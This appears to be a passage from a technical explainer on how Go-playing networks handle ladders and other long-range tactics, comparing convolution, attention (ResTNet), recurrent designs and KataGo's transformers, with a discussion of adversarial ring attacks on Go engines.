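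The solver identifies the part of the board its proof depends on, called the *relevance zone*. If the stones inside the zone stay the same, the group lives whatever is outside it. The solver can therefore ignore irrelevant moves and reuse a proof in other positions. In one problem, reusing proofs cut the search from 373,086 positions to 12,566.

This addresses a weakness of ordinary tree search, which must solve the same ladder again whenever something changes elsewhere on the board. If an engine could store a zone for the ladder from (4,4), one proof would cover all 32 positions that differ only by exchanges in a far corner. The zone would have to include the ladder's whole path. In one of the book's problems, the solver produced an unexpectedly large zone because it kept giving atari even though a shorter solution was available.

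A neural network guides the solver, but a wrong evaluation only slows it down. In one problem, the network gave Black a value of 0.99 in a position where White can live. The search gradually corrected this to −0.95 and then proved the result. In KataGo, by contrast, the ladder code supplies the exact answer as input, and the network produces the final evaluation.

Like ladder features, the proofs answer a narrow question. In one problem, the solver chose a move that the book rejects because it leaves the group with less territory. The group lives either way, and the solver did not take territory into account. In another problem, it found a second correct answer that the book doesn't mention.

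Five minutes is also far too slow for an input an engine needs at every position. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each self-play move, including all 1,600 visits. The proofs are more practical as training and test material. According to the study, the network may have misjudged some positions because their patterns were rare in its training data. The study suggests adding more problems that contain these patterns.

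## Changing the architecture: attention compared with convolution

Another remedy is to replace some of the convolutions with layers that link distant points directly, so that the network can learn ladders and other long-range tactics itself instead of receiving the answer as an input from ladder code. The usual choice is *self-attention*, the main component of the *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models. Ju and colleagues built such a Go network, ResTNet, and found considerably more information about ladders in it than in a convolutional network with the same number of blocks.

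### How attention links distant points

A transformer treats the board as 361 separate items, one for each point. From the numbers stored at each point, an attention layer computes three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The queries and keys determine which points influence each other, and the values are the information that they pass on. In the version that ResTNet uses, the influence of point j on point i depends on a score

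s(i,j) = q(i) · (k(j) + a(i,j)) / √n

where n is the length of the lists and a(i,j) holds learned numbers for the distance and direction from i to j. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,m))

where the sum runs over all points m. Point i then receives the weighted average of all the values on the board. A layer normally does this several times in parallel with different learned numbers, and each copy is called a *head*.

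Global pooling also covers the whole board in one layer, but it sends the same summary to every point. Attention computes a separate weighted average for each point, and the weight given to another point depends on what is at both points and on their relative position. Reading a ladder requires this kind of information.

For example, suppose an attention head has to judge the ladder from (4,4), with the path again treated as a single diagonal. Let every stone score 20, and let every point d steps ahead on the diagonal score an additional 20 − d. A White breaker at (16,16) then scores 28, while stones off the diagonal score only 20. The breaker gets e⁸ (about 3,000) times the weight of any of those stones, so its value dominates the average at (4,4). A Black stone at (10,10) would score 34 and outweigh the breaker by about 400 to 1. A single layer can therefore find the first stone that the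 chase will meet, at any distance.

Training may not find this solution, and a real network would need a more complicated one because the real path is six diagonals wide. Attention also doesn't remove the problem of learning each length separately. The numbers in a(i,j) can differ for every distance, so a network that has learned the right score for a stone 11 steps away may still need examples with a stone 12 steps away.

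Attention's extra links also take time to compute. A 3x3 convolution connects each point to nine points, which makes 3,249 links on a 19x19 board. Attention connects every point to every point, which makes 361 × 361 = 130,321 links. It has no built-in preference for neighbouring points, so it has to learn from examples that liberties and groups depend on which points touch.

### ResTNet's mixture of blocks

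ResTNet combines the two kinds of layer. Write R for a residual block and T for a transformer block with four attention heads. Ju and colleagues trained 11 arrangements of six blocks on a 9-by-9 board, using a million self-play games and about 200 GPU-hours for each. Every network then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. Six of the arrangements show the pattern:

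| Arrangement | Time per evaluation | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
| TTTTTT | 8.1 ms | 39.9% |
| RRRRTT | 4.2 ms | 51.8% |
| TRRRRT | 4.6 ms | 43.9% |
| RRRTRT | 4.6 ms | 49.1% |
| RRTRRT | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |

Attention alone did much worse than convolution alone. The best arrangement of the two, RRTRRT, took about 49% longer per evaluation than the convolutional network but won more games when given the same thinking time. Ju and colleagues think this repeating pattern lets the network recognise local shapes first and then connect them across the board.

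The order of the blocks made a surprisingly large difference. RRRTRT differs from RRTRRT only in having its first transformer block one place later, but it won almost 12 percentage points fewer games. Some of that gap could be luck in training, since a second training run of the same arrangement might have come out differently. The margins of error, about 2 points, cover only the randomness of the test games.

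For the full 19-by-19 board, Ju and colleagues compared two ten-block networks, the convolutional RRRRRRRRRR and the ResTNet RRRTRRTRRT. To save computation, they trained both on a million games by strong amateurs (7 to 9 dan) on the Go server Tygem instead of on self-play. Against four 10-block KataGo networks, with five seconds per move, the convolutional network won 53.6% of 2,000 games and ResTNet won 60.9%, a gain of roughly 50 Elo points. Because both networks had equal time, this gain already accounts for any slowdown from the attention layers. Attention could have helped with many things besides ladders, so we can't tell from the win rates how much of the gain came from better ladder reading.

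### What the ladder scores mean

Ju and colleagues tested ladders separately. They collected about 1.66 million ladders from Tygem games for training (the main text has 1,655,000 and the appendix 1,665,000) and another 166,500 for testing. They kept one ladder per game, at the point where it begins, and balanced the set so the defender escapes in half of the ladders.

They then froze both networks and added a probe called a *ladder head*, a small extra output trained to give 1 if the defender escapes and −1 if not. An output above 0.5 counted as "escape", one below −0.5 as "capture", and anything in between as wrong. The head got 59.15% right with the convolutional network and 80.01% with ResTNet.

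The ladder head's 59% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin flip, because the head loses a point whenever it is unsure and a coin always gives an answer. If training minimised the squared error, as is usual for this kind of output, the head's best output is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of escape. The head would then have to be more than 75% sure of either result for its output to count as an answer. A head with no information about ladders would always output about 0 and score 0%.

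The published scores don't reveal how often each head gave an answer, so they fit very different levels of accuracy:

| Ladders answered | Correct among those, convolutional network | Correct among those, ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 89% |
| 80% | 74% | 100% |
| 70% | 85% | impossible |
| 59% | 100% | impossible |

If the heads' confidence was accurate, requiring an answer on every ladder would make the convolutional network's head correct on between about 70% and 90% of them, and ResTNet's on between 80% and 95%. These ranges overlap. ResTNet's head clearly gave more answers that were both correct and confident, but some of the 21-point gap could come from unsure outputs by the convolutional network's head rather than wrong answers. Counting the unsure outputs would settle this.

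Like any probe, the ladder head doesn't measure how the network plays, because the policy might not use the information the head detects. Running both networks on Du's paired boards, with and without a ladder breaker, would test whether their policies use it.

Ju and colleagues argue that the head can't recognise ladders unless the network has already learned something about them. That depends on how much the head can calculate for itself, because the activations also contain the positions of the stones. Training the same head on two untrained networks, one of each type, would give a baseline.

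ResTNet still gave a wrong or unsure answer on about 33,000 of the 166,500 test ladders, compared with about 68,000 for the convolutional network. Wu's short ladder-reading procedure should get nearly all plain ladders right. Some of ResTNet's errors may come from the choice of positions. The Tygem test uses ladders that have just begun, and Du found that Leela Zero was less accurate on those.

Ju and colleagues don't break the errors down by distance to the ladder breaker. If ResTNet is better because attention carries information further, most of its gain should come from ladders whose breaker is far away. An equal gain with the breaker three points away and twelve points away would suggest that the attention layers help in some other way, perhaps by identifying which stones are on the edge of the ladder's path.

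The baseline also has only ten blocks, barely enough for its convolutions to reach across the board, so the test compares attention with a shallow convolutional network. Ten blocks may be enough in principle, since Leela Zero's 40-block network registered ladder breakers within about five, but Leela Zero's 10-block network didn't distinguish between working and broken ladders in xela's test. Testing a 20-block or 40-block convolutional network trained on the same games would show how much of ResTNet's advantage extra depth could match.

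One figure in the study suggests how ResTNet might handle ladders. Three Black stones can escape by running to another Black stone further along, and one attention head gives high weight to all four, as a detector of ladder breakers should. But the network has 12 heads, each with a separate map for every point on the board, so a single position has 4,332 maps, and one could show this pattern by chance. High weight also doesn't prove that the information affects the move, though activation patching could test whether it does.

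### Ring-shaped groups: a disagreement that may not be one

Two studies tested whether attention helps with large groups that close into a ring, and their results seem to conflict. Both used an adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained to beat KataGo. The adversary plays poorly in general but gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring while KataGo still evaluates it as safe.

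Ju and colleagues took 24 games with such rings and gave each network an extra output predicting who would own each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The squared error is 4 for a confidently wrong prediction and 1 for an output of 0, which favours neither side. The average error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. The improvement is large, but ResTNet's average is still slightly worse than always predicting 0. In 11 games its error was above 1, compared with 20 games for the convolutional network.

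They then had both networks play the adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.4% of games and ResTNet in 23.9%. ResTNet did better from every starting position, although the number of successful attacks against it ranged from 0 to 15 out of 30 games, depending on the position.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Vision transformer*, replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. They estimate that their engine, at 32,768 visits per move, is about as strong as the best professionals. It beat one professional and split two games with another. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against this engine at 512 visits, but after further training against the transformer, it won 78% even when the engine used 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, also beat the engine with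 the same strategy. *Vision transformer* concludes that convolution isn't the root cause of the weakness.

These results are compatible. Ju and colleagues measured how well ResTNet resists an adversary trained against KataGo, and the vision transformer also resisted that adversary well. It started losing most of its games only after the adversary adapted to it. ResTNet might suffer the same fate, but Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against it. (The 23.9% and 2.5% aren't comparable either, because ResTNet's games started with a ring already on the board.)

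The two networks also differ in their mix of layers and training, so ResTNet could really be more robust. But attention only makes it easier to combine information from different parts of a ring. The network still has to learn how to do this in training, and rings are rare in ordinary games. So a network can get many more rings right and still make enough errors for an opponent to find.

Another of the vision transformer's losses shows a similar dependence on training. The professional Ryan Li beat it in a game with the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner sequence that earlier engines had also misplayed. KataGo's developers had corrected this weakness by training on hand-built positions. The transformer wasn't trained on those positions and appears to have had the same weakness despite its different architecture.

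The adversary's 78% is weak evidence of how often such an engine would misread an ordinary ladder, because ladders are far more common than rings. But it suggests that an engine with a good average on Tygem positions would still be vulnerable to an opponent who searches for its worst ladders.

### Transformers in working engines

KataGo began moving to transformers in 2026. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to support them. According to KataGo's training site, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The project uploaded the first transformers to its public training run on 25 August and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. By 15 September, training was fast and healthy, but investigations suggested that unresolved training problems were holding the transformers back.

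Greater efficiency should mean more strength for the same computation. The site's main rating graph can't confirm this, because it compares networks at equal visits, which favours slower ones. The site's rough estimate is that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that is 100 points stronger at equal visits but half as fast would probably be weaker given equal time.

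AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, switched to KataGo's strongest transformer soon after the release. Its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports significantly stronger analysis, including fewer misreadings in complicated fights, at essentially the same speed and with the same number of playouts. The announcement gives no test results and doesn't mention ladders.

KataGo's update notes don't include a ladder test or mention whether the transformers still receive the four ladder inputs. If they do, good ladder play by the new networks would be weak evidence about the effect of attention. A clean comparison needs a convolutional network and a transformer, each trained on the same games with and without the ladder inputs. If attention makes up for the missing inputs, removing them should weaken the transformer's ladder play much less than the convolutional network's.

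Others had already tried transformers on board games. Ju and colleagues describe work by Sagri and colleagues, who trained one on KataGo's self-play games and got a higher win rate than with a residual network when the engine ran without a GPU. Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post* quotes the Leela Chess Zero team's estimate that the policy of its strongest transformer, without search, is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than that of its best convolutional network. That is a large gain, but the rules of chess directly link distant squares. In Go, most of what matters in a typical position is local, which may be why ResTNet did best with mostly convolutional blocks.

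### Repeating a layer instead

A *recurrent* network applies the same layer, with the same weights, over and over. For ladders, the repeated layer could be a residual block that copies the breaker signal along the diagonal. In symbols, if h(t) stands for all the numbers on the board after t passes, each pass computes

h(t+1) = h(t) + F(h(t), x)

where x is the original board and F is the repeated calculation. An ordinary residual network has a different F in every block.

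Repeating F addresses a different problem from attention:

| Design | Layers needed to cross 18 points | What it must learn for each extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | At least 18 | The copying rule again, in another layer |
| Attention | 1 | The right score for another distance |
| Recurrent convolution | At least 18, all using the same weights | Nothing new, if the copying step is accurate enough |

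A recurrent network could in principle learn from seven-point ladders and then read a twelve-point ladder by making more passes. It also needs fewer weights. With 256 channels, the two convolutions in a residual block have about 1.2 million weights, so ten separate blocks have nearly 12 million, while one block repeated ten times has 1.2 million. But both networks take about the same time to run.

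The repeated step has to be very accurate, because small errors accumulate. If each step preserves 95% of the signal, 54% remains after 12 steps and 40% after 18. The network also has to keep finished answers stable, so that the extra passes a long ladder needs don't spoil the result for a short one.

Repeating a single block throughout the network would probably weaken its play in other positions, because recognising local shapes and choosing a move require different calculations. A more practical design would use ordinary blocks at the beginning and end, with a repeated block between them. The engine could then run the repeated block a few times in most positions and more times when a long ladder is possible, although each extra pass leaves less time for search.

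None of the engines described so far uses a recurrent network, and nobody seems to have published a ladder test for one. The test proposed earlier, which leaves some ladder lengths out of training, would suit all three designs. Leaving out every ladder longer than 7 points would be even more informative. A recurrent network that had learned the general step should still read the longer ladders if it makes enough passes, while the attention network would have to extrapolate its scores to distances it had never needed in training.
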